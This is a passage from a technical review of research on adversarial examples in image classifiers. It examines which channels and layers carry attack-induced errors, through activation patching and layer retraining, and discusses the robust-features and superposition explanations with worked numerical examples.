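In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested whether a channel that responds to, say, bird heads in ordinary pictures still responds to them after an attack. They attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 all at once, using an iterative optimiser instead of FGSM. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, they made ten adversarial versions, aimed at the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest probabilities. Then, for each channel, they collected the 1% of original pictures and the 1% of attacked pictures that activated it most.

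Channel 147 in the last pooling layer of VGG-16 responded to bird heads in the original pictures. After the attack, it no longer responded to pictures of real birds and responded most strongly to various other objects, most of which the network now classified as birds.

To check this pattern across all the convolutional layers, Dong and colleagues compared the classes of the original pictures and the attacked pictures that activated each channel most. For channels that respond to specific objects, the classes of the original pictures were closer to the target classes of the attacked pictures than to the attacked pictures' true classes. This tendency was stronger in more specific channels.

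They concluded that such channels don't really detect objects or parts, but the evidence shows only that the channel is an unreliable detector under attack. It responded to bird heads in ordinary pictures, and a perturbation could produce the same response without a bird head. Their sample also consists of the strongest 1% of responses, so it doesn't show what the channel does on a typical attacked picture.

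In a shorter paper with the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) used network dissection to count the channels that matched a labelled concept. The attack was an iterative one aimed at the least likely class. The table gives the percentage of channels that matched objects and textures, including results for two networks after adversarial training with an added penalty on the activation shift:

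| Network | Objects, original | Objects, attacked | Textures, original | Textures, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17.2 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 12.1 |
| VGG-16 | 34.6 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 33.8 | 6.1 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 30.9 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 33.8 | 6.8 | 21.3 | 15.0 |

In the normally trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18, more than four-fifths of the object channels no longer matched any object after the attack. Adversarial training preserved most of the texture channels, but in ResNet-18 it preserved hardly any more object channels than normal training did.

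The 2017 paper also measured distances to real images in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-18, attacked images were 1.34 times as far from real images of their true class as those real images were from each other. Their distance to real images of the target class was 0.76 times the usual distance between the two classes. The second ratio was 0.80 in AlexNet and 0.73 in VGG-16.

The attacked images may have moved towards the target class, but moving towards the average of all the classes could produce similar numbers, because a typical activation vector is only about 1/√2, or 0.71, times as far from the average of many vectors as it is from another typical vector. The channel results are better evidence of direction, because the bird-head channel responded to images attacked towards "bird" in particular.

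### Scoring each channel's vulnerability

In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an interactive tool that ranks the 512 channels of a network's last convolutional layer. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a wide ResNet-18 for Places365, a dataset of scenes, and attacked both with seven steps of PGD at 8/255.

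One of the two scores measures how much the area where a channel responds overlaps with the regions of the image most vulnerable to the attack. To find these regions, a small patch of the attacked image is copied into the original, and the resulting fall in the true class's probability or rise in the wrong class's is recorded. Repeating this across the image gives a map of vulnerable regions.

Xu and colleagues did the reverse. They removed patches of the perturbation from the attacked picture and measured logits instead of probabilities. When a prediction is confident, its probability barely changes until its logit is only slightly above the next highest, so a probability map can miss a patch that causes much of the damage. Overlap between a channel's activation and the vulnerable region is also weak evidence about that channel's role. If a cat's face is vulnerable, every channel that responds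 to the face will have high overlap, whether or not it affects the label.

The other score starts with each channel's contribution to a class's logit, which is the channel's pooled activation multiplied by its weight for that class. Li and colleagues calculate a typical range of contributions for the true class and another for the wrong class, then rank the channels by the gap between the two ranges.

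The gap between a channel's contributions to two classes can be large even if the attack doesn't change the channel's activation, because the two classes have different weights. Suppose a channel's activation is 2 both before and after the attack, with a weight of 0.5 for "plane" and −0.5 for "car". It contributes 1 to "plane" and −1 to "car", a gap of 2 both before and after the attack, so it adds nothing to the change in one class's lead over the other.

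The clearest cases in the paper do involve changed activations. An attack that changed the classification from "boxing ring" to "martial arts gym" strongly suppressed channel 470, which had responded to the ropes around the ring, and strongly promoted channel 29, which responded to the people inside it. In CIFAR-10 pictures of planes misclassified as cars, channel 476 stopped responding to the planes' wheels and channel 214 started responding to them. The reverse happened in pictures of cars misclassified as planes. The wheels still affected the network's last convolutional layer, but through a channel that counted as evidence for the wrong class.

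The cockpit case is different because a single channel seems to change its role. An attack on a picture of a cockpit raised the probability of "airplane cabin" from 0.000 to 0.693. Channel 154 responded to the instrument panel before the attack and to the window afterwards. Li and colleagues found similar changes in other cockpit pictures. They suggest that the attack hid a feature specific to cockpits and amplified one that cockpits share with cabins.

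### Sparse autoencoders

One channel may respond to several unrelated things, which makes its rise or fall hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them by approximating a layer's activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, h ≈ Σ_j a_j v_j. Training pushes most of the weights a_j to zero for any one image. Each direction v_j is called a feature and ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing.

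In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a variant of this method to a ResNet-18. They reserved part of the autoencoder for concepts chosen in advance, such as "beard" and "eyes", and trained it to give each concept a score and a location. In one test, they compared the scores of correctly classified, misclassified and FGSM images. Like a probe's output, these scores show only that a concept can be read from a layer. To test whether the classifier uses the concept, Ding and colleagues also edited the scores to try to correct wrong predictions.

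In an appendix to *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report what they call a preliminary study of CLIP's image encoder, a transformer. They used autoencoders that expand 768 activations into 49,152 features, and collected 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images (ε = 0.02, about 5/255) to compare the features before and after the attack. The autoencoders had learned from ordinary images, so a change in a feature could partly reflect the autoencoders' failure to represent attacked images.

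For models that answer questions about pictures, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) ranks features by the difference between their average scores on original and attacked images. This ranking identifies the features that change most, whether or not they affect the answer.

### Did the most changed channel cause the error?

The most direct evidence in these studies comes from switching channels off. Xu and colleagues silenced ten channels in the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-152, choosing ones that were sensitive to attacks and matched human concepts. As a control, they silenced ten random channels instead. Accuracy, in percent, was:

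| Channels silenced | Original images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| Ten at random | 77.0 | 40.5 | 14.3 |
| Ten sensitive ones | 75.9 | 60.1 | 33.6 |

Silencing the sensitive channels more than doubled accuracy under the 100-step attack, while silencing random ones didn't help. The sensitive channels therefore contributed to the errors, but they weren't the whole cause, since the network still misclassified two-thirds of the images. The result depends on running PGD with the channels already silenced, because otherwise the attack can't adapt by changing other channels, and the benefit may be exaggerated.

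A large change can be misleading without a test like this. Li and colleagues discuss channel 403, which responded to a cat's face before an attack and to its feet afterwards, when the network output "dog". They think this shift helps explain the error. But average pooling discards positions, so channels with activations (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 8) both become 2. If the channel's average stayed the same, the shift from face to feet can't have affected the label.

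A strong response in one part of an image may be caused by something elsewhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that features in a vision transformer often depend on parts of the image away from where they are most active. For example, a feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose. Units deep in a convolutional network also depend on large areas of the image, so a strong response at the cockpit window doesn't prove that the window caused it.

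A feature can also be informative without determining the predicted label. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on unattacked pictures with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Blurring the regions where selected features were active weakened the evidence for the predicted class more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features had a much smaller effect and never changed the prediction, presumably because the classifier had other evidence from the same regions.

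The choice of examples is another problem. In the boxing-ring and cockpit cases, Li and colleagues started with the pictures whose true-class probability had fallen most, then looked at channels near the top of their rankings. Among 512 channels, some are likely to suggest a plausible explanation. Comparing the effect of silencing the rope channel with that of silencing random channels, across many boxing-ring pictures, would show how much the rope channel matters.

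Restoring one channel can correct the label even when that channel's change wasn't enough to cause the error. In the four-channel example, restoring either A or B to its original value corrects the label, while restoring C, which changed most, doesn't. But giving only A or only B its attacked value in the original image doesn't cause the error, because the target class still trails by 0.95 or 0.45. The error requires both changes, so a fair test has to restore channels in the attacked image and also insert their attacked values into the original.

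## Which layers cause the error: swapping activations and retraining layers

When an attack changes both a channel and the label, the channel may have caused the wrong label or may only have changed alongside it. Observing more attacked images can't settle this, because the attack always changes both. A researcher can settle it by intervening, which means changing only that channel, keeping every other activation in the layer as it was, and letting the later layers compute a label. Any difference in the output must then come from that channel.

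Activation patching does this by mixing two runs of the network. Let h_i be channel i of a layer for the original image, and h'_i the same channel for the adversarial image. For a chosen set of channels S, the mixed representation is

h_i^S = h'_i if i is in S, and h_i otherwise.

Channels can be swapped in either direction, and *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out that the two directions test different things. Inserting attacked channels into the original image's run tests whether they are enough to break the prediction, while restoring original channels in the attacked image's run tests whether they are enough to repair it.

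Swapping a complete layer is uninformative if the whole signal passes through it. The later layers then receive exactly what they received in the other run, so they produce the other run's label, whether the layer is the first or the last. For part of a layer, the true class's lead over the wrong class changes by about

Σ_{i∈S} v_i·(h'_i − h_i),

where v_i is the gradient of the lead with respect to channel i. Over all channels, this sum is the same at every such layer. Patching can therefore show how the error is spread over a layer's channels, but it can't single out one layer as the place where the error is.

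### Attacked channels in the original image's run

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the first kind of swap "Adversarial Intervention". They applied it to the first convolution of three networks, using Auto-PGD with a budget of 8/255 for colour pictures and 0.3 for handwritten digits. They kept only test images that the network classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The full attack reduced it to 0%.

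They didn't pick channels by any score. They tried every combination, which means 560 ways of choosing three channels out of 16. For the network with 32 channels they stopped at sets of four, of which there are already 35,960. The table gives the damage done by the most harmful sets:

| Dataset | Network | Channels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Four convolutions | 7 of 16 | More than 70 |
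| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 1 of 16 | Up to 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 3 of 16 | Up to 98 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | EfficientNetV2 | 4 of 32 | More than 50 |

Most other sets of three channels in the ResNet-20 had little effect, so a few channels account for much of the damage. The channels that did the most damage alone also did the most in sets of three.

The jump from 19 to 98 points could occur even if the channels don't reinforce each other. For example, if the true class leads by 10 and each channel lowers that lead by 4, the true class stays ahead after one or two channels, but three produce an error.

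How few channels suffice also depends on the attack. With the Carlini-Wagner attack and HopSkipJump, which needs only the network's outputs, Coppola and Lee had to swap almost all 16 channels to cause a similar collapse. A likely reason is that these attacks stop near the decision boundary, while Auto-PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. Suppose that three channels carry 30% of an attack's effect and that effects simply add up:

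| True class's lead | Attack that overshoots | Attack that stops at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 10 | 10 |
| Attacked image | −40 | −0.1 |
| Original image, three attacked channels inserted | −5 | 7.0 |
| Attacked image, the same three channels restored | −25 | 2.9 |

Under the first attack, swapping the three channels can break the prediction but not repair it. The reverse is true under the second attack. So when a few channels are enough, that is partly a sign that the attack overshoots. FGSM wasn't tested, but it would probably need more channels because it usually raises the loss less than Auto-PGD at the same budget.

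The ranking of channel sets by their effect on the logits was nearly the same for all three attacks. This suggests that which channels are vulnerable depends more on the network than on the attack, at least in this one ResNet-20.

Coppola and Lee also found that filters with larger weights tended to be more vulnerable, and suggested that larger weights magnify the perturbation. This can't be the whole explanation in a standard ResNet, because batch normalisation follows each convolution and rescales every channel to a standard spread. Doubling a filter's weights therefore leaves the normalised channel essentially unchanged. Weight size may instead correlate with something else, such as which patterns the filter detects.

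### Original channels in the attacked image's run

*What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?* (Rathi and Yu, 2024) patched in the other direction. It is a Stanford course project with a small sample and few controls, so its numbers deserve less weight than its method. Rathi and Yu attacked 256 ImageNet pictures with ten steps of PGD, aiming each at a random class. Each step changed a pixel by at most 0.001, so the total change was at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255. The attack lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 74.22% to zero.

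They then restored one channel at a time, in every convolutional layer, and measured

patch effect = (m_patched − m_attacked) / (m_original − m_attacked),

where m is the original class's logit minus the target's. An effect of 0 means that restoring the channel did nothing, and 1 means that it recovered the whole original lead.

The best channel for each picture had an effect about 0.2 above the average channel's. In one example, the best channel reached 0.208 while the average was 0.002. An effect of 0.2 is a large share for one channel out of thousands, but it rarely restores the original label. The original class overtakes the target only if its lead before the attack was more than four times the target's lead afterwards. In the paper's examples, the network was about as confident in the wrong class as it had been in the right one.

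Rathi and Yu also restored small circuits (connected channels in several layers). Most circuits had two or three channels, and the largest had 11. The average effect rose only to 0.26. In one case, restoring a circuit changed the label from "ox" back to "wooden spoon" with 99.83% confidence, but Rathi and Yu don't report how often this happened. Their significance tests add little evidence because the tests compare the largest effect among thousands of channels with zero, and the largest of so many values would almost always be positive.

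No channel worked for all pictures. The 256 pictures had 184 different best channels. The number of different best channels fell to 54 when all 256 attacks started from the same picture and aimed at different classes, and to 87 when they started from different pictures and aimed at the same class. The best channel therefore depends on both the true class and the target, as expected near the output from the arithmetic of promotion and suppression.

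In 254 of the 256 cases (99%), the best channel was in the 32nd of GoogLeNet's 57 convolutional layers or a later one. Those layers contain only about 57% of the network's channels, even though they are wider than the earlier ones.

The patches don't establish Rathi and Yu's conclusion that GoogLeNet processes original and attacked pictures similarly in its early layers. Restoring every channel of the first convolution would restore the label completely, so that layer carries the whole error too. Its channels probably each carry a small share, while channels near the output respond to particular objects and can carry more. This explanation also fits Coppola and Lee's result for the first layer of the ResNet-20. They inserted channels instead of restoring them, their attack overshoots, and the layer has only 16 channels.

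In their last experiment, Rathi and Yu changed each attacked picture slightly until its best channel matched the original, and the classifier then labelled 21.86% of the pictures correctly. They take this as evidence that one channel is enough to reconstruct a correctly classified picture. However, changing the pixels also changes all the other channels, and almost any further optimisation may stop an attack from working. They did not run the obvious control of matching a randomly chosen channel instead.

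A successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause either, because intervening on a different layer might also work. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, in which patching any one of the first three feed-forward modules was enough to change the answer from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner".

### Mixtures that no image produces

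A mixed representation combines activations from two images, and the network may never compute that combination from a real image. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is common. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the values produced by natural images fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is √2 r. The same problem arises for nearly every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

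Such a mixture is harmless if it differs from a natural representation only in directions that don't affect the later layers' output. But it can also switch on units that are off for natural images. In the disc, a unit that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5r) is always off, because h₁ + h₂ never exceeds about 1.41r. At the mixed point the sum is 2r, so the unit outputs 0.5r. If this unit supports the original class, the patch could restore the original label through a unit that plays no part in classifying natural images.

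Grant and colleagues found that several methods for intervening on language models produce mixtures outside the natural range, but they stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods. In an image classifier, the risk of such mixtures should grow with depth. A mixture is never further from the original's activations than the fully attacked version is, and in the first layer that distance is small. In the last layers, the attack can shift activations by as much as the distance between unrelated images, so a mixture could end up far from both the original and the attacked activations. Most of GoogLeNet's best channels are in those layers.

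Control experiments can reduce the risk. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states, testing on new examples, and checking that removing a component destroys the behaviour that restoring it brings back. For an attacked cat picture, one could patch the same channels with activations from a different cat picture. If this corrected the label just as well, the repair would come from generally cat-like activations rather than from undoing the attack's particular changes.

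### Retraining part of the network

Patching changes activations but not weights. Retraining changes the weights, to test which layers have to learn from attacked images before the network can resist them.

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules. They trained a whole network on either ordinary or attacked images, then reset some modules to random weights and retrained them on the other kind of image, keeping the rest frozen. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, they used seven steps of PGD at 8/255 for the training attack and 200 steps for the test attack.

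In one study, networks resisted the attack only if their early layers had learned from attacked images. Retraining only the late layers didn't help. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the benefit levelled off after the first seven layers, and no single layer accounted for it. In the one ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the middle modules mattered as well. The researchers conclude that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient.

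Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, give results that contradict the strict version of this claim. They used a ResNet with 17 convolutions, not counting those on its skip connections, and tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. After training the whole network one way, they froze the part before or after a cut, reset the other part and retrained it. Accuracy under attack, in percent, was:

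| Before the cut | After the cut | Part trained last | Cut after 5 convolutions | After 9 | After 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adversarial | Later | 43.10 | 17.45 | Failed to learn |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | Early | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | Later | 1.43 | 12.47 | 29.34 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | Early | 13.58 | 29.83 | 45.81 |

A fully adversarially trained network classified 48.38% of attacked images correctly, and an ordinary one classified none correctly. A network whose first five convolutions were never trained on attacked images still reached 43.10%. Adversarially training only those five convolutions was not enough. It gave 1.43% in one network and 13.58% in another, which had barely learned the task and had an accuracy of 16.98% on unaltered images.

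Accuracy under attack depends heavily on which layers are trained last. When the layers before the first cut had ordinary training and the layers after it had adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 43.10% if the later layers were trained last and 0.21% if the early layers were. In the first case, the later layers trained on attacks that had passed through the ordinary early layers, so they could learn to compensate. In the second, the early layers trained only on unaltered images, and their training did not penalise sensitivity to small changes. Robustness therefore depends on how the early and later layers interact, and it is misleading to attribute it to one set of weights.

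The later layers have more trouble compensating as the ordinarily trained part gets longer. When that part covered nine convolutions, accuracy fell to 17.45%, and with one or two more convolutions the later layers couldn't learn at all. Bakiskan and colleagues think the perturbation has grown too large by then. They also measured the activation shift at each layer relative to the size of the original activations. The gap in this relative shift between ordinary and adversarially trained networks widened fastest in the early layers.

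The best support for the importance of early layers comes from retraining one layer of a robust network on ordinary images:

| Layer retrained in the robust ResNet | Retrained on ordinary images | Retrained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 14.09% | 48.14% |
| First convolution of the fourth group | 32.56% | 47.62% |
| Final linear layer | 45.05% | 47.43% |

The control in the right-hand column shows that resetting and retraining a layer does little harm in itself. Replacing the first layer with an ordinary one removes most of the robustness, while replacing the last removes almost none. This makes sense if the first layer can pass on fragile pixel patterns that the rest of the network has not learned to handle, whereas the final layer can only recombine features that are already fairly stable.

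One weak layer can undo much of a network's protection against attack. In the reverse experiment, retraining a single layer of an ordinary network on attacked images never raised accuracy under attack above 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

The paper's case for early layers rests partly on loss rather than accuracy. With the first five convolutions adversarially trained and the rest retrained normally, the loss under attack fell from about 38 to 20, but accuracy reached only 1.43%. A loss of 20 still gives the true class a probability of about two in a billion. The early layers made the network less confident in its errors but prevented hardly any of them. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences in these tables may be due to chance, but the main differences are too large to be.

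### Late activations unlike those of any real class

Siddiqui and Breuel also looked at whether attacked images produce the late-layer patterns of real classes. They took 100 samples from each of 1,000 images at four depths in a ResNet-50, where each sample was the set of channel values at a random position in the activation maps. They then plotted the samples from original and attacked images together using t-SNE.

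In the ordinary network, the activations of attacked and unattacked images already differed after the first block, and after the fourth they hardly overlapped. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that attacked images produce new activation patterns rather than reproducing those of another class. The map doesn't show the target class separately, but if the attacked images lie apart from all the unattacked ones, they also lie apart from those of the target class.

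t-SNE can exaggerate such a gap. Siddiqui and Breuel got similar results with UMAP and a third mapping method, but these may share the fault. The result is also compatible with the bird-head channels that responded to attacked pictures of other objects. An attack can drive a few channels to the values typical of its target while giving the layer as a whole a combination that real birds never produce.

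After adversarial training, the two groups overlapped closely at every depth. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that the attacks that still succeed probably turn one natural pattern into another. A simpler explanation could be that most attacked samples stay close to their originals, because activations in adversarially trained networks shift less under attack.

### Where an error starts and where a probe can read it

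In an attacked ResNet-152, the layer probes described earlier could still detect the original class in most layers and detected the target class only near the output. The retraining results, however, suggest that the early layers cause the error. These findings are compatible if the error can arise in more than one part of the network.

The error starts in the pixels, and Coppola and Lee's swaps show that first-layer activations are enough to pass it on. Swapping identifies the activations that carry the error at a given depth. Retraining identifies weights that could stop the error, which are not necessarily the weights that allow it. In Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet, for example, later layers learned to compensate for five sensitive convolutions before them. A probe detects only movement along the directions it uses to separate the classes.

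Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probes on a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes in unattacked pictures. A transformer keeps one vector, called a token, for each patch of the picture, plus an extra token from which it computes its answer. Huang and Chang copied a shape's token from a picture with two shapes into the same place in a picture with one. Both pictures had that shape there, so the true count didn't change. In the middle layers, the copy changed the network's answer from one to two, although probes could read the count only poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes read the count from these tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect.

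The architecture partly explains the second finding. The classifier takes only the extra token as input, and the other tokens have few or no layers left in which to influence it. Convolutional classifiers usually average over all positions, so they have no equivalent. The finding for the middle layers is more relevant to attacks, because in the attacked ResNet-152 too, activations determined the network's answer at depths where probes couldn't yet decode it.

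## Why the attack moves activations in the directions it does

Swapping activations and retraining layers can reveal which parts of a network carry an error, but not why the attack shifts the activations in one direction rather than another. Part of the answer follows from the gradient. As before, the pixel gradient is Jᵀv, where v is the gradient of the loss at one layer's activations and J is that layer's Jacobian. A small step along it shifts the activations in the direction

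J Jᵀ v,

while an FGSM step shifts them by about ε J sign(Jᵀv). Neither shift has to point along v. Suppose two channels affect the loss equally, so that v = (1, 1), but they depend on different pixels and one responds ten times as strongly to pixel changes as the other. Then J Jᵀ v = (1, 100), and the more sensitive channel moves 100 times as far.

An attack mostly moves activations that respond strongly to small pixel changes and that later layers use. There are two main accounts of why training produces so many of them. One is that faint patterns in the images predict the class, so the network learns to detect them. The other is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature also changes the values that later layers read for other features.

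### Faint patterns that predict the class

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that attacks use patterns that help classification but that people don't notice. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

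For example, suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.2.

| | Average of y·f(x), original | Average of y·f(x), attacked |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Second number | 0.98 | −0.98 |

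The second number separates the classes almost perfectly, while using the first alone misclassifies about 16% of images. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier relies mainly on the second number, which the attacker can reverse. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also makes a classifier sensitive to a direction in which the data hardly vary. In their case that direction need not help classification, whereas in this example it provides the best evidence of an image's class.

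### Learning the right classes from wrong labels

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that all looked mislabelled. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image to make an ordinary ResNet-50 assign it to the next class in the list, using 100 steps of PGD and limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length to 0.5. They then labelled each altered image with that next class, so an image of a cat was labelled "deer", and trained a new network on the results.

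A network that learned from the visible content of this training set would classify every real cat as a deer. Yet the new network classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the attack instead aimed at a random class for each image, so that the visible content had almost no relation to the label, accuracy was 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with fixed target classes and 87.9% with random ones. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target classes.

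A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat, and only 16.2% of its answers matched. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. The new network's answers matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time and the true labels 5.8% of the time. It learned from the visible content because the perturbations contained no useful patterns.

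The attack may also add faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that these account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. The version with shifted labels is less open to this objection, because most of its robust features point to the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the definition of usefulness and proposes measuring it across different training methods instead of just one.

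Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the last layer before the logits resembled those of a given training image. This is the feature-matching idea that Sabour and colleagues used for attacks, but without a tight limit on the pixel changes. They did this once with an adversarially trained network's activations and once with an ordinary network's, then trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, was:

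| Training images | Training method | Unaltered test images | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Rebuilt from robust network's activations | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network's activations | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network when the training images had been rebuilt to contain mainly what a robust network's last layer represented. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data. But that robust network had itself been adversarially trained, so the result doesn't show that robust features can be found without adversarial training.

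If attacks add patterns that real target-class images contain, the activation shift should partly resemble the response to those images. The bird-head channels that responded to other objects after an attack towards "bird" fit this prediction. Adding such patterns would also explain why attacks transfer, meaning that images attacked on one network often fool another, because networks trained on similar images learn to use similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original ResNet-50's adversarial images. But five architectures is a small sample, and similarity to the ResNet-50 could affect both measurements.

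### Attacks that other networks ignore

Not every successful attack works this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack to fool one network without fooling others trained for the same task. Let f be the network under attack and f₁ to f₁₀ ten other ResNet-18s. The attack minimises

L(f, x', t) + average of L(f_i, x', y),

so it pushes f towards the target class t while pushing the other ten towards the true class y. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the shifted-label experiment. The results on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

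| Attack | Limit | Fools f | Fools a new network | Retrained network: true labels | Retrained network: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 per pixel | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| PGD with the ten other networks | 8/255 per pixel | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD | Length 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| PGD with the ten other networks | Length 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

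The altered attack fooled its own network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one. The retrained network learned the shifted labels from the visible content. An attack can therefore exploit weaknesses specific to one network, and Nakkiran calls these weaknesses bugs.

The retraining result is weaker evidence than the transfer result, because the attack's objective makes the first likely. Pushing ten other networks towards "cat" can add faint cat patterns to an image that the training set labels "deer". A new network trained on such images is then even more likely to associate cats with that label. So the perturbations may contain useful patterns of the original class, rather than no useful patterns.

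Nakkiran removed any plausible non-robust feature from the data. Each image was all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of only 0.01 then changed the network's answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch produced a robust network. Memorising the wrong labels had made the network's output change steeply near the data.

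In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such attacks exist. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features cause some of the vulnerability. They also pointed out that the attacks that failed to transfer were the ones whose images failed to train a new network to classify ordinary images, which supports their explanation of transfer.

But they also argued that a network trained on the shifted-label images learns the non-robust patterns better than the visible content. This was true of their own attack (43.7% against 16.2%) but not of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD attack at 8/255 (23.7% against 40.4%), so how much a network learns from the perturbations depends on the attack. None of these experiments used FGSM.

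### What happens when features share directions

Superposition concerns how a layer stores features, whatever patterns in the image they detect. As in a sparse autoencoder, write the layer's activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions,

h = Σ_i a_i v_i,

where a_i is the amount of feature i in the image and v_i is a vector of length 1. A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of its direction with h:

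v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i).

The sum on the right is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features. It disappears if all the directions are perpendicular. But a layer with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so some must overlap if it represents more than d features.

Take three features in two dimensions, with invented names: "cat" points along (1, 0), "dog" along (0, 1) and "grass" along (0.71, −0.71). The network answers "cat" or "dog" according to which reading is higher. An image contains 0.6 of the cat feature, 0.8 of the dog feature and no grass, and the attack adds 0.2 of grass:

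| | Cat | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts in the original image | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Readings from the original image | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| Amounts after the attack | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Readings after the attack | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

The network now classifies the image as "cat", although the amounts of the cat and dog features haven't changed. Adding grass raises the cat reading because the grass and cat directions overlap, and lowers the dog reading because the grass and dog directions partly oppose each other. If all three directions were perpendicular, each reading would equal the amount of its feature, and adding grass wouldn't change the classification.

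The attacker can do better by changing all three amounts in proportion to their effects on the difference between the cat and dog readings, which are 1 for cat, −1 for dog and 1.41 for grass. A change of (0.05, −0.05, 0.07), which has length 0.1, makes the two readings equal, and half of its effect comes through grass. Without superposition, making the readings equal takes a change of length 0.14, and the image then actually contains as much of the cat feature as of the dog feature.

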